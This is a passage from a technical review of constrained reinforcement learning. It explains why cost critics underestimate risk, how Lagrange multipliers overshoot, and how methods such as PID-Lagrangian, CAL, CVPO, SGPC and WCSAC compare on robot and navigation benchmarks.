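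The bias can also be much larger. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a SAC-Lag agent whose predicted Q_c fell to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100. The paper attributes this to the actor minimising λQ_c when nothing stops the prediction from falling. The agent adjusted the multiplier λ using the measured cost of actual episodes, but this did not protect the critic. The remedy was to prevent the critic from predicting less than zero. This rules out such a collapse, but the critic can still predict 1 when the true value is 5.

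### What stored data and rare costs add

This bias can arise without off-policy learning, but stored data can make the initial errors larger. The buffer may hold few actions like a′, the current policy's action in the training target, and Wu and colleagues expect larger errors for this reason. The bias from minimisation grows in proportion to these errors. An off-policy agent may use its prediction for a′ in many updates before it takes a similar action, whereas an on-policy agent would soon try a′ and record the result.

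*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2023) tested the effect of ignoring the mismatch between old data and the current policy. The paper's algorithm predicts how an update will change the cost of the worst episodes, weighting each stored action according to how likely the new policy is to take it. A variant that treated the stored data as if the current policy had collected them led to more constraint violations.

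Old data did little harm once the algorithm corrected for the mismatch. When Kim and Oh enlarged the buffer from 20,000 to 100,000 steps in a navigation task, total violations during training fell from about 52,800 to 45,700. SAC-Lag avoids the variant's mistake in its critic updates because it draws a′ from the current policy, but it still has to extrapolate when a′ is unfamiliar.

The states in the buffer can also lower the average that the agent compares with the limit. Early in training, the Ant mostly stands or stumbles, and those states stay in the buffer after it has learned to run. If the current policy needs 50 steps to accelerate from a standstill to a speed that incurs costs, then Q_c at the standstill is 0.99^50, or 61%, of its value at that speed. An average over many such states is lower than the average over the states the running Ant visits, even if the critic's estimate for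 each state is correct.

Estimates can also stay too low because costs are rare. A new network typically predicts values near zero, while the true Q_c is zero or positive, so the critic's estimates start out too low wherever there is danger. The critic can correct them only by learning from costly steps. If one step in a thousand incurs a cost, 77% of random batches of 256 steps contain no cost. Training on a costly step first raises the estimate for that step, and estimates for earlier states rise only through further updates.

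Small samples also make estimates of rare events unreliable. If an action causes a collision once in a thousand attempts, an agent that has tried it 500 times has a 61% chance of having seen no collisions, and so no evidence of danger. Otherwise, it has seen at least one and estimates the risk at twice the true rate or more. These estimates are right on average, but the policy favors actions that have caused fewer collisions than expected so far, so the estimates for the actions it chooses tend to be too low.

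Wu and colleagues observed this difficulty in PointButton2, a navigation task with rare costs. They had deliberately raised their cost estimates, but early in training the raised estimates still did not exceed the true cost, although they did in Hopper. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses a separate buffer for steps that contain or lead to violations, so that the critic keeps training on them after they have become rare. Li and colleagues consider low cost estimates, more than exploration, to be the main obstacle in navigation tasks.

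### Why errors in cost do more harm than errors in reward

A reward critic can be badly wrong without affecting the policy. If it overestimates every action by 10, the best action still has the highest estimate, and the policy's gradient is the same. Van Hasselt and colleagues make this point about uniform overestimates. Errors in reward estimates cause harm when they differ between actions and so change how the actions rank.

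Errors in estimated cost can also change how actions are ranked, but even a uniform error is harmful because the agent compares Q_c with a fixed limit d. If the critic underestimates every cost by b, the policy update at a given λ is unaffected, since the gradient of Q_c does not change. But the multiplier λ stops rising when the estimate equals d, which means the true cost is d + b. For the Ant, b = 0.5 means 30 violations per episode instead of 25.

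When the true cost is close to the limit d, even a small error can put the estimate on the wrong side of it. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes the same distinction between reward and cost for agents that learn only from a fixed dataset, where a cost estimate that is too low can lead the agent to accept an unsafe policy.

An agent can update λ using the measured cost of episodes instead of the critic's estimate, as OmniSafe's version of SAC-Lag does. An error that is the same for all the critic's estimates then has no effect. However, the gradient of the penalty still comes from the critic, so the policy can move towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates more than it does for other actions.

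### Measurements of the bias

Researchers measure the bias by pausing training, running the current policy many times, and comparing the discounted cost with the critic's prediction. Wu and colleagues did this for SAC-Lag on two tasks, averaging over 100 episodes per comparison. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy complied poorly with the cost limit. The paper shows the size of the bias only as curves.

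Gao and colleagues averaged over 1,000 episodes, which cuts the random error in the measured cost to about a third. They tested two on-policy methods, CPO and PID-Lagrangian. CPO, by Achiam and colleagues, restricts how far each update can move the policy. PID-Lagrangian, by Stooke and colleagues, is designed to keep λ from overshooting. With both methods, the critics consistently underestimated the cost during training across several tasks.

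The bias therefore also occurs in on-policy learning, although it probably does more damage in off-policy learning. An on-policy agent can check whether it satisfies the constraint without using the critic, and needs the critic mainly to judge which actions to change. The usual form of SAC-Lag relies on the critic for both. The two studies used different algorithms and tasks, so comparing them cannot show how much stored data adds to the bias.

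Minimisation may not be the only cause of the measured bias. As an Ant learns to run faster, its true cost rises, and a critic trained on slower behaviour will lag behind and underestimate it. However, lag should produce overestimates when the cost falls again, so it does not easily explain a bias that persists throughout training.

Another experiment by Gao and colleagues supports the minimisation argument more directly. They trained two cost critics and used the higher of the two predictions, so an action's estimated cost was too low only if both critics underestimated it. This reduced the bias in two navigation tasks but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remaining bias to errors the two networks share.

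### How low estimates draw the agent towards danger

Gao and colleagues also argue that underestimating cost changes where the agent goes. Suppose a robot can reach its target sooner by driving through a hazard. The shortcut adds 1 to the expected reward and 3 to the expected cost, but the critic predicts a cost increase of only 0.2. At λ = 1, the shortcut appears to raise the penalised value by 0.8, when it actually lowers it by 2. The policy therefore moves towards the hazard, and the agent crosses it while collecting data, even with no exploration beyond its usual noise.

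The crossing provides data that correct the underestimate, whereas overestimates often go uncorrected, as in the maze of McCarthy and colleagues. But this means the agent corrects its underestimates mainly by committing violations. An Ant sets eight torques in every state, so after learning the cost of one movement it can still find others whose cost the critic underestimates.

The network may also forget the cost of a hazard once the policy avoids it, because new safe steps gradually replace the old violations in the buffer. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents forgot dangerous states and returned to them under a new policy. A large buffer delays this forgetting, but in a buffer of a million steps, a few hundred violations make up a tiny share of each batch.

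## How the penalty weight reacts late or in the wrong direction

An agent with accurate cost estimates can still exceed its limit, because the Lagrange multiplier λ takes time to grow large enough to hold the policy at that limit. Each update changes λ by the learning rate η times the excess, which is the estimated cost minus the limit. If the Ant's estimated Q_c is 5.0 and its converted limit is 2.5, the excess is 2.5. At η = 0.0003, one plain gradient step raises λ by 0.00075, so λ needs about 1,300 updates to grow by 1. With one update per environment step, that takes a little over one episode, during which the Ant commits violations at a rate of 50 per episode instead of the allowed 25.

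The steps in λ shrink as the policy approaches the limit. At an excess of 0.25, λ needs about 13,000 updates to grow by 1. Some agents use a much lower learning rate. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) sets η to 0.00001 for running robots, so an excess of 2.5 would have to last for 40,000 updates, or 40 episodes, to raise λ by 1. Optimisers that rescale each gradient, such as Adam, would change these counts. How far λ has to rise depends on the units of reward. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the right λ by 10.

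### One cycle of the multiplier

A simple model shows why λ overshoots. Let e be the excess and λ* the price at which the policy's cost would stay constant. Suppose each policy update lowers e by a(λ − λ*), so the cost falls when the price is above λ* and rises when it is below. Meanwhile, each multiplier update raises λ by ηe. Combining the two gives the equation of a weight on a spring,

e″ = −aη e,

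where e″ is the second derivative of the excess, with time counted in updates. The excess swings around zero with a period of 2π/√(aη) updates.

Take a = η = 0.0003 and λ* = 2.5, and let the Ant start exactly at its limit with λ = 0:

| Updates | λ | Q_c | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 5,200 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 50 |
| 10,500 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 15,700 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
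| 20,900 | 0 | 2.5 | 25 |

The Ant starts with no penalty, so it speeds up and breaks the limit. After 5,200 updates the penalty weight λ reaches the right value, but violations are at their peak, so λ keeps rising. By the time the Ant is back at the limit, λ is twice the right value, and the Ant slows down until it commits no violations. λ then falls back to zero, and the Ant crosses the limit again. The Ant averages 25 violations per episode over the cycle, so an average over all of training would look compliant even though the Ant spends half its time above the limit.

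Stooke and colleagues derive a more general version of this equation with a damping term that depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint, so the swings can die down. In control engineering terms, the ordinary update of λ is integral control, because λ is a running sum of past errors. With an on-policy agent, they saw oscillation or slowly settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. In one task with a four-legged robot, cost and λ were a quarter of a cycle apart, as in the table.

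Off-policy learning adds another delay, because the cost critic needs time to learn the cost of a changed policy. In the model, if λ responds to the excess from 1,000 updates earlier, each swing is about two and a half times as large as the one before, until λ or the cost reaches zero. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the alternation between violations and excessive caution to a lag between λ and the policy. According to the paper, the oscillation gets worse when a neural network sets a separate λ for each state.

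### Why a higher learning rate has a price

Making η four times larger in the model halves both the period and the peak excess. Stooke and colleagues also found that as they raised the learning rate, the cost oscillations became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared. However, the reward also fell, because λ jumped between extremes and the agent could no longer improve its reward steadily.

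λ jumps because of its update rule. For a fixed policy, the update minimises λ × (d − cost). *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exact minimum is at λ = 0 when the cost is below d and at the largest permitted λ when it is above, even if the cost is known perfectly. The faster λ learns, the closer it comes to switching between these two values. Proofs that the method converges assume instead that λ changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that many policies may therefore break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

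### Estimates on the wrong side of the limit

λ moves in the right direction, however slowly, only if the critic's estimate is on the correct side of d. Suppose the Ant's true Q_c is 2.7, slightly over the limit, but the critic predicts 2.3. λ should rise by 0.00006 per update but falls by that amount instead. After 10,000 updates it is 0.6 lower when it should be 0.6 higher, and the policy has had a growing incentive to speed up. If the true value is 2.3 and the critic predicts 2.7, λ rises and the agent gives up reward even though its cost is already under the limit.

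The same error of 0.4 does little harm far from the limit. If the true Q_c were 6.0, the critic would predict 5.6, and λ would rise about 11% more slowly than it should. Updates in the wrong direction are therefore most likely late in training, when a good agent operates close to its limit. Because λ adds up the errors, random overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, but a persistent underestimate, which minimising predicted cost tends to produce, accumulates.

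### Averages over states the policy has left

λ can also move the wrong way when every estimate is correct, because old states in the replay buffer distort the average Q_c. Wu and colleagues update λ from replay-buffer batches, as do Liu, Zhang and Cong.

Suppose the Ant has collected 400,000 steps at low speed and then learns to run. In the states it now visits, its Q_c is 3.0, or 30 violations per episode. In the old, slow states, Q_c is only 1.8 because the Ant would first have to accelerate. After another 100,000 steps, a fifth of the buffer comes from running, and the average is

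0.2 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.04.

This is below 2.5, so λ falls even though the policy is over its limit. If the policy stayed the same, the average would take 560,000 steps of running to pass 2.5, or 560 episodes with five violations too many in each. The same delay also keeps λ too high for a while after the Ant has learned to slow down.

OmniSafe's SAC-Lag avoids this by measuring cost on recent episodes. Yu and colleagues also compute λ from recent training or evaluation episodes in the SAC version of their method. The resulting λ is noisier because it is based on less data.

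### Responding to the size and growth of the excess

The PID-Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues replaces the running sum with three terms. After each round of data collection, with measured cost C and previous cost C_prev, the agent computes

I ← max(0, I + C − d)

λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, C − C_prev)).

The proportional term, with gain K_P, reacts to the current excess. The integral term is the ordinary multiplier with learning rate K_I. The derivative term reacts to a rise in cost, even when the cost is below the limit, but not to a fall.

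Suppose the limit is 25 violations per episode, the cost has just risen from 30 to 40, and the running sum I is now 115. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1, the proportional, integral and derivative terms are 1.5, 1.15 and 1.0, so the penalty weight λ is 3.65. If the cost then drops to 20, λ falls to 0.6. With the integral term alone, λ would have fallen only from 1.15 to 1.10, so the policy would still be penalized almost as heavily even though the cost was below the limit.

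In the spring model, the proportional term adds friction:

e″ + aK_P e′ + aη e = 0,

where e′ is the change in the excess per update. With the values in the table, the oscillation disappears at K_P = 2, and the peak excess falls from 2.5 to about 0.9, or 34 violations per episode instead of 50. Some integral control has to remain. A proportional term alone is zero at the limit, so it could not supply the positive λ needed to keep the policy there.

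Stooke and colleagues found that proportional control removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of learning rates and kept the reward high, while derivative control prevented overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit. They used on-policy PPO and fed measured episode costs to the controller. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and ordinary Lagrangian versions of TRPO, another on-policy algorithm, even after considerable tuning. Ji and colleagues warn that gains that are too high make λ oscillate and gains that are too low make it respond slowly again.

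The off-policy evidence is also mixed. Liu, Zhang and Cong tested SAC with PID and ordinary Lagrangian multipliers on eight tasks. The PID version had a lower final cost than SAC-Lag in four tasks and a higher one in the other four. A PID rule cannot correct a biased estimate, and if its input comes from a critic, the derivative term also reacts when the critic's prediction changes but the policy does not. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends PID control with a controller that estimates unknown disturbances to the cost and compensates for them, and it treats the PID and ordinary updates as special cases of this method.

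Yu and colleagues instead compute λ afresh from a batch of episodes. Their rule combines the average cost with a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised reward, and a quadratic term keeps λ from jumping. If every episode had the same cost C, the result would be

λ = β(2C − d), cut off at zero and at a maximum,

where β sets the strength of the response. The penalty would therefore start at half the limit, before any violation.

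With PPO, training under the ordinary multiplier left the Ant above the limit in 38.7% of logged updates and Walker2d in 41.7%. The new rule reduced these shares to 6.7% and 13.0%. On the Ant, the average change in λ per update was more than ten times larger under the new rule (0.087 against 0.0075), so a steadier cost does not require a steadier λ, as long as λ moves at the right time. Starting early does not fully explain the improvement, because a simpler rule with a fixed threshold at half the limit still left the Ant above the limit in 24.8% of updates.

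These training figures come from on-policy agents. For SAC, Yu and colleagues give only average costs and rewards. The Ant's cost fell from 42.5 to 14.6, below the limit of 25, while its reward rose from 1,870 to 2,317.

### A penalty that changes within one update

CAL, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, uses an augmented Lagrangian. When the constraint is active, the policy maximises

Q_r − λ(Q_c − d) − (c/2)(Q_c − d)²,

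averaged over states and actions, where c is a positive constant and not the cost of a step. Differentiating with respect to Q_c shows that the quadratic term replaces λ in the policy update with

λ̃ = max(0, λ − c(d − Q_c)).

The stored λ still changes slowly, but λ̃ depends on the current estimate. Suppose λ = 2, d = 2.5 and c = 10, the value that Wu and colleagues use for most tasks. If Q_c rises to 2.7, λ̃ is 2 + 10 × 0.2 = 4, so the penalty doubles at once. With Q_c at 2.7, the ordinary update at η = 0.0003 would need more than 33,000 steps to raise λ from 2 to 4. If Q_c falls to 2.4, λ̃ drops to 1, and at 2.3 or below it is zero. The policy can then return to seeking reward without waiting for λ to fall, which avoids much of the overcautious phase of the cycle.

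The quadratic term acts much like proportional control, and Stooke and colleagues show that both add damping. Wu and colleagues prove that with a large enough c, the updates of the policy and λ shrink steadily near a local optimum. Without the term, at c = 0, their agent oscillated severely, which hurt both reward and compliance. When c was too large, reward improved more slowly. Wu and colleagues chose c = 100 for the Ant and 1,000 for the Humanoid, but their cost in those tasks was the robot's speed itself, so these values do not apply to a cost of 0 or 1. The augmented form also reduced the oscillation of λ and brought the policy within its limit sooner in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), which uses a different kind of policy network.

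A penalty weight that responds quickly makes the agent more sensitive to errors in the cost estimate. If the true Q_c is 2.7 but the critic predicts 2.3, λ̃ falls from 2 to 0, and a policy that is over its limit receives no penalty. An ordinary λ would have stayed near 2 for thousands of updates. This is one reason to combine the quadratic term with deliberately raised cost estimates, as CAL does.

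### Solving for the multiplier

Constrained variational policy optimisation (CVPO; Liu et al., 2022) does not use a learning rate for λ. It alternates between a constrained optimisation step and a supervised learning step.

In the first step, the agent draws a batch of states from the replay buffer and samples several actions from its policy in each. It then looks for new probabilities q for these actions that give the highest average Q_r, subject to two conditions: the average Q_c must not exceed the limit, and q must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the current policy π. The solution has the form

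q(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp((Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a))/τ).

The temperature τ controls how far q departs from π. The problem is convex, so the agent can solve for λ and τ directly, and the solution is unique under mild conditions.

Suppose a state has two actions that π chooses equally often. Running fast has Q_r = 10 and Q_c = 4, and running slowly has Q_r = 8 and Q_c = 1. To average a cost of 2.5, the agent must choose each half the time, which requires equal exponents: 10 − 4λ = 8 − λ, so λ = 0.67. If the limit were 1.6, the agent could run fast only 20% of the time, and with τ held at 1 the required λ would be 1.13. The agent finds either value in one calculation, whatever λ was before.

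In the second step, the policy network learns to imitate q, again within a KL limit. This limit stops the network from fitting the current batch too closely. When Liu and colleagues removed the KL limit, the agent failed to meet its cost limit in a task where a car robot presses buttons.

CVPO removes the delay in λ, but it still relies on the critic and on buffer states, so an underestimate or an outdated batch can produce the wrong λ immediately. If no distribution close enough to π meets the cost limit, λ has no finite solution. Each update also takes more computation. In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues found that at least three quarters of CVPO's episodes in the last fifth of training had costs below the limit. In later tests by Liu, Zhang and Cong, its average final cost was within the limit of 25 in seven of eight tasks and 25.1 in the other.

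### Keeping up the pressure after the policy complies

Liu, Zhang and Cong's Safety-Guiding Policy Constraint (SGPC) addresses the phase of the cycle when λ falls and optimizing for reward moves the policy back over the limit. It adds a second multiplier, μ, that never decreases. This multiplier pulls the actor towards nearby actions with a lower predicted violation.

To find such an action, the agent searches at random around the actor's own action a for each state in a training batch:

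1. It draws small corrections Δa from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 and clips them so that a + Δa stays within the robot's limits.
2. It adds a correction of zero to the list, which then has 16 entries for running robots or 64 for navigation.
3. It picks the correction with the lowest value of 0.1 × ‖Δa‖₁ + max(0, Q_c(s, a + Δa) − ĝ − d).

Here ‖Δa‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to the action, for example over the Ant's eight torques, and ĝ is an adjustment to the cost estimate. Suppose for now that ĝ is zero, the limit is 2.5, and the actor's action has a predicted Q_c of 3.1. Making no correction scores 0.6. A correction of total size 0.8 that lowers Q_c to 2.6 scores 0.08 + 0.1 = 0.18, and one of size 1.2 that lowers it to 2.4 scores 0.12, the lowest and therefore best of the three. If the original prediction were 2.55, making no correction would score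 0.05, which is better than any correction larger than 0.5. The rule therefore leaves small violations uncorrected unless a very small change repairs them.

The adjustment ĝ is meant to remove the critic's overall error. It equals the average predicted Q_c in the batch minus the average discounted cost measured in recent episodes, and the rule subtracts it from each prediction. If the critic predicts 2.0 on average and the measured cost is 2.6, ĝ is −0.6, and a prediction of 2.3 becomes 2.9. Liu, Zhang and Cong call this adjustment a heuristic, because the two averages cover different states and different remaining times.

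The mismatch can make the search less cautious. Suppose a perfect critic gives an average Q_c of 2.5 over a batch of mostly running states. The measured discounted cost counts from the start of each episode, when the Ant is standing still, and might be only 1.5. Then ĝ is +1.0, and subtracting it from an action's true Q_c of 3.2 gives 2.2, which appears to be safely under the limit.

The actor's loss is an equal mix of the SAC-Lag loss and a guided loss. The guided loss evaluates reward and cost at the corrected action a + Δa, which it treats as a fixed target for the actor, and adds μ‖Δa‖₁. After each update, μ grows by a separate learning rate times the average size of the corrections. At the rate of 0.0001 used for running robots and an average size of 0.5, μ takes 20,000 updates to grow by 1. When the search returns only zero corrections, the pull toward corrected actions disappears,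 but μ keeps its value. If the policy later crosses the limit and the search finds a better action, the pull resumes with μ at its earlier value, whereas the penalty weight λ would have to build up again.

The ordinary λ becomes less responsive in this design because the agent updates it from the predicted cost of the corrected actions, which is usually lower than the predicted cost of the actor's own actions. The update also omits the adjustment ĝ, so an underestimate of the cost can still move λ in the wrong direction.

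SGPC changes only how the actor trains. While collecting data, the robot executes the actor's original action, even if the search would have found a safer one. SGPC can therefore lower the training cost only by producing a better target policy, not by acting on the behaviour gap directly.

Liu, Zhang and Cong trained each agent with five random seeds, for one million steps in four of the velocity tasks and three million in the other tasks. They then ran 500 evaluation episodes per method. The table gives the average test cost with the reward in brackets, at a limit of 25:

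| Task | SAC-Lag | SAC-PID | CVPO | SAC with SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 22.1 (1,331) | 27.9 (1,618) | 10.7 (1,659) | 7.0 (2,886) |
| HalfCheetah | 195.3 (3,322) | 3.0 (2,521) | 19.2 (1,988) | 0.0 (2,658) |
| Hopper | 17.1 (932) | 34.1 (1,128) | 10.8 (1,244) | 4.0 (1,121) |
| Walker2d | 27.1 (921) | 17.1 (1,608) | 14.8 (2,144) | 1.5 (2,831) |
| Humanoid | 0.5 (5,974) | 8.9 (5,697) | 2.1 (3,006) | 0.0 (6,006) |
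| PointGoal1 | 21.3 (20.6) | 26.5 (26.2) | 24.9 (26.8) | 12.6 (25.6) |
| CarGoal1 | 25.9 (34.8) | 23.1 (34.8) | 23.5 (34.3) | 13.0 (31.8) |
| PointButton1 | 26.9 (32.6) | 22.0 (33.2) | 25.1 (32.4) | 14.4 (29.4) |

SGPC had the lowest cost of the four methods in every task. On Ant and Walker2d, it also earned far more reward, partly because its results were more consistent. The standard deviation of its reward on Ant was 96, compared with 1,789 for SAC-Lag. In CarGoal1 and PointButton1, the lower cost came with a lower reward. Individual navigation episodes could still exceed the limit, since the cost in PointButton1 averaged 14.4 with a standard deviation of 19.6.

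At a stricter limit of 5, SGPC's average cost was below 2 in all four tasks tested, while SAC-Lag's reached 32.7 on Hopper and 10.4 on Walker2d. But SGPC's reward in PointGoal1 fell to 18.7, while CVPO earned 25.8 there with a cost of 7.3.

The pull towards corrected actions appears to matter more than the search. When Liu, Zhang and Cong kept the search but removed the μ term, the cost on Walker2d rose from 1.5 to 14.0 and the reward fell from 2,831 to 861. Searching more candidates did not reliably lower the cost. On Hopper, it was 4.0 with 16 candidates, 41.9 with 64, 18.9 with 256 and 1.0 with 1,024, so with five seeds some of the differences between methods may be due to chance. All these costs were measured at test time, and the paper does not report how many violations occurred during data collection.

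## Making cost estimates deliberately cautious

Updating the multiplier faster does not help when an agent's critic predicts a cost of 2.3 but the true cost is 2.7. Several methods therefore raise the estimate before comparing it with the limit. It is difficult to choose where to raise it and by how much. The agent still exceeds its limit if they add too little, and it gives up reward or avoids safe actions if they add too much.

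### An upper bound from several critics

CAL, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, trains an ensemble of cost critics. In place of Q_c, it uses an upper confidence bound, both when it updates the policy and when it updates λ:

Q_UCB(s, a) = mean + k × standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the critics' predictions for that state and action. Running robots get four critics and navigation robots six. The constant k is 0.5 in every task except PointPush1, where it is 0.8.

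Suppose five critics predict costs of 2.4, 2.45, 2.5, 2.55 and 2.6 for the Ant's familiar trot. The standard deviation is 0.07, so at k = 0.5 the bound is 2.54, barely above the mean of 2.5. For an untried gallop, they predict 0.5, 2, 3, 5.5 and 9, which gives a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 3.0 and a bound of 5.5. The amount added to the mean is large only where data are scarce, and it shrinks as the agent gains experience of the gallop.

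The bound does not correct errors that all the critics share. If every critic predicts 2 for an action with a true cost of 4, the standard deviation is zero and no value of k raises the estimate. Shared errors are plausible because the critics learn from the same data. Each critic also learns from its own prediction for the next state, without the added k standard deviations, so the bias can still build up inside the ensemble and CAL only offsets it afterwards.

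Setting k to zero leaves the plain ensemble mean. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this led to many more violations, and in PointButton2 and CarButton1 the agent never settled within its cost limit. Raising k generally lowered the cost in both training and test episodes, but too large a k limited the reward. A margin is also hard to set through k alone, because it equals k times the ensemble's disagreement, which changes throughout training.

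CAL therefore relies on its augmented Lagrangian to keep the policy from oscillating. A steadier policy collects more data in the same region, so the critics' estimates there become more similar. In Hopper and PointButton2, the standard deviation of these estimates fell towards zero during training and the bound approached the true cost. Adding critics also tended to lower the cost, though the benefit was clearer in the difficult CarButton2 than in the other two tasks.

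### CAL on benchmarks and in advertising

When CAL appeared in 2024, Wu and colleagues used six random seeds to compare it with three off-policy methods: SAC with a PID multiplier, CVPO, and Worst-Case SAC, which limits the cost of the worst episodes. They also plotted the spread of costs in each quarter of the training episodes. CAL learned faster than all three methods and had fewer violations during training. In Hopper and PointButton2, its training cost became steadier from quarter to quarter and moved closer to the limit. An agent with a much larger k but no augmented Lagrangian had more violations than CAL, so a moderate margin with a steady policy worked better than a large margin alone.

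CAL received more updates than the other methods in the comparison, 20 per environment step in most tasks. However, raising the other methods' update rate in Hopper and PointButton2 increased their reward but did not improve their compliance with the cost limit. A more important limitation is that the velocity tasks used the robot's speed itself as the cost signal. A critic learns from such a signal at every step, whereas a cost of 0 or 1 is informative only near the threshold.

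They also tried CAL on a real advertising platform, where an automated policy bids for advertising slots. The policy scales each bid by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. It tries to maximise the advertisers' total payments while giving each advertiser at least a target return on investment. The trial covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records over four weeks. The policy could change only once a week, so a bad policy would have kept bidding for days. In the last two weeks, the results were:

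| Method | Payments, week 3 | Violation rate, week 3 | Payments, week 4 | Violation rate, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 208.7 | 18.15% | 226.4 | 17.26% |
| CUP | 59.5 | 20.88% | 95.8 | 19.50% |
| CVPO | 25.2 | 21.38% | 51.1 | 20.52% |
| SAC-PID | 29.7 | 23.12% | 58.2 | 23.07% |
| Worst-Case SAC | 0 | 22.57% | 25.6 | 22.70% |

CUP is an on-policy method that corrects each new policy towards satisfying the constraint. The payments are on a normalised scale, so their ratios mean little. CAL had the highest payments and the lowest violation rate, but it still missed the return target in more than one case in six. Unlike a robot's task, this one starts with the constraint violated, and the policy can satisfy it only as revenue comes in.

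### Limiting the cost of the worst episodes

Because the limit applies to the average cost, an agent with perfect cost estimates can still exceed it in most episodes. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-step example in which each move has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the limit is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but in 81% of episodes it moves twice and exceeds the limit with a cost of 2.

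Worst-Case SAC (WCSAC) limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases, instead of the average over all cases. Suppose ten episodes have costs of 0, 0, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30, 60 and 100. The average is 25, so the agent meets a limit of 25 on average cost. At α = 0.5, the CVaR is the average of the five highest costs, which is 45. At α = 0.2 it is 80, and at α = 0.1 it is 100. At α = 1, the CVaR equals the ordinary average.

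To estimate the CVaR, the agent learns the mean Q_c with one network and the variance V_c of the future cost with another. If the cost of a step depends only on the state and action, the variance follows the rule

V_c(s, a) = γ² (average of V_c(s′, a′) + variance of Q_c(s′, a′)).

So the agent can learn V_c from stored steps in the same way as Q_c. It then treats the future cost as normally distributed, which gives

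CVaR_α = Q_c + (φ(z_α)/α) √V_c,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and z_α the point below which a fraction α of it lies. The factor in front of √V_c is 0.20 at α = 0.9, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1.

WCSAC's formula resembles CAL's, but its standard deviation measures how much the cost varies by chance, while CAL's measures how much its critics disagree. Suppose a moving obstacle hits the robot in one of every five crossings, at a cost of 10. The average cost is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, however many crossings the robot makes. With enough data, CAL's critics would all estimate 2, so its margin would vanish, while WCSAC would keep a large one. For an action that the robot has never tried, CAL's critics may disagree widely, but WCSAC's variance network may output a number near zero because it has no data either. WCSAC's margin is meant to cover chance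 variation in the cost, so it covers an underestimated mean only by accident. Wu and colleagues also found the learned variance less stable than the spread of an ensemble, and suggest this as one reason why WCSAC did worse than CAL.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simple navigation task with one fixed hazard and a limit of 15. They trained each agent with three seeds and then ran 300 test episodes:

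| Agent | Average cost | Average of the worst tenth | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lag's average cost of 14.3 was within the limit, but the worst tenth of episodes contributed 14.2 of it. With α = 0.1, WCSAC kept the average cost of even the worst tenth below 15. The agent stayed well away from the hazard, and its average cost over all episodes was less than a tenth of what an ordinary limit would allow, but it earned less reward than SAC-Lag. Lower values of α also led to fewer violations during training.

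The assumption of a normal distribution fails when costs have a long tail. The ten episodes above have a standard deviation of about 30, so the formula gives a CVaR of 78 at α = 0.1, when the true value is 100. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) showed the same failure in a game about spies who trade information against the risk of discovery. In one version, unsuccessful spies retire early, so the distribution of the total cost has two peaks. Agents trained with the normal approximation exceeded the cost limit at low values of α, where the designer had asked for the most caution. Agents trained with a critic that learned the shape of the distribution met the limit at every α tested, although they became more cautious than necessary as α fell.

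WCSAC limits the cost still to come, regardless of how much the episode has already incurred. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) instead gives the policy a running total and penalises only the cost above the budget. With a budget of 25, three of the ten episodes above exceed it, by 5, 35 and 75, which averages 11.5 over all ten. In CarGoal1, an agent with an ordinary limit averaged just below the budget, but some episodes cost more than twice the budget. Penalising the excess brought its average close to zero for a fairly small loss of reward. These are test costs, so they do not show how many violations the agent committed during training.

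### Pooled and trimmed quantiles

A quantile critic predicts several quantiles of the cost instead of a single average. The prediction for the 90% quantile, for example, should exceed the actual cost nine times out of ten. Training penalises this prediction nine times as heavily for being too low as for being too high, which pushes it towards the 90% quantile. The average of all the predicted quantiles approximates Q_c.

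Li and colleagues' algorithm, COX-Q, uses truncated quantile critics. It pools the quantiles that several critics predict, sorts them, and drops the lowest when estimating cost and the highest when estimating reward. Suppose three cost critics predict (0, 1, 2, 5), (0, 1, 3, 6) and (1, 2, 3, 8). The twelve numbers average 2.67, and dropping the two zeros raises the average to 3.2.

Trimming changes the critics' training target, so its effect builds up from one state to the next. At γ = 0.99, an upward shift of 0.025 per step can accumulate to +2.5, and small underestimates accumulate the same way. Dropping a few quantiles can therefore offset a large bias or create one. The right number to drop depends on the task, and the rule does not adjust it during training. The margin CAL adds to its cost estimate, by contrast, does not enter the critics' targets, and it shrinks as the critics agree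 more closely.

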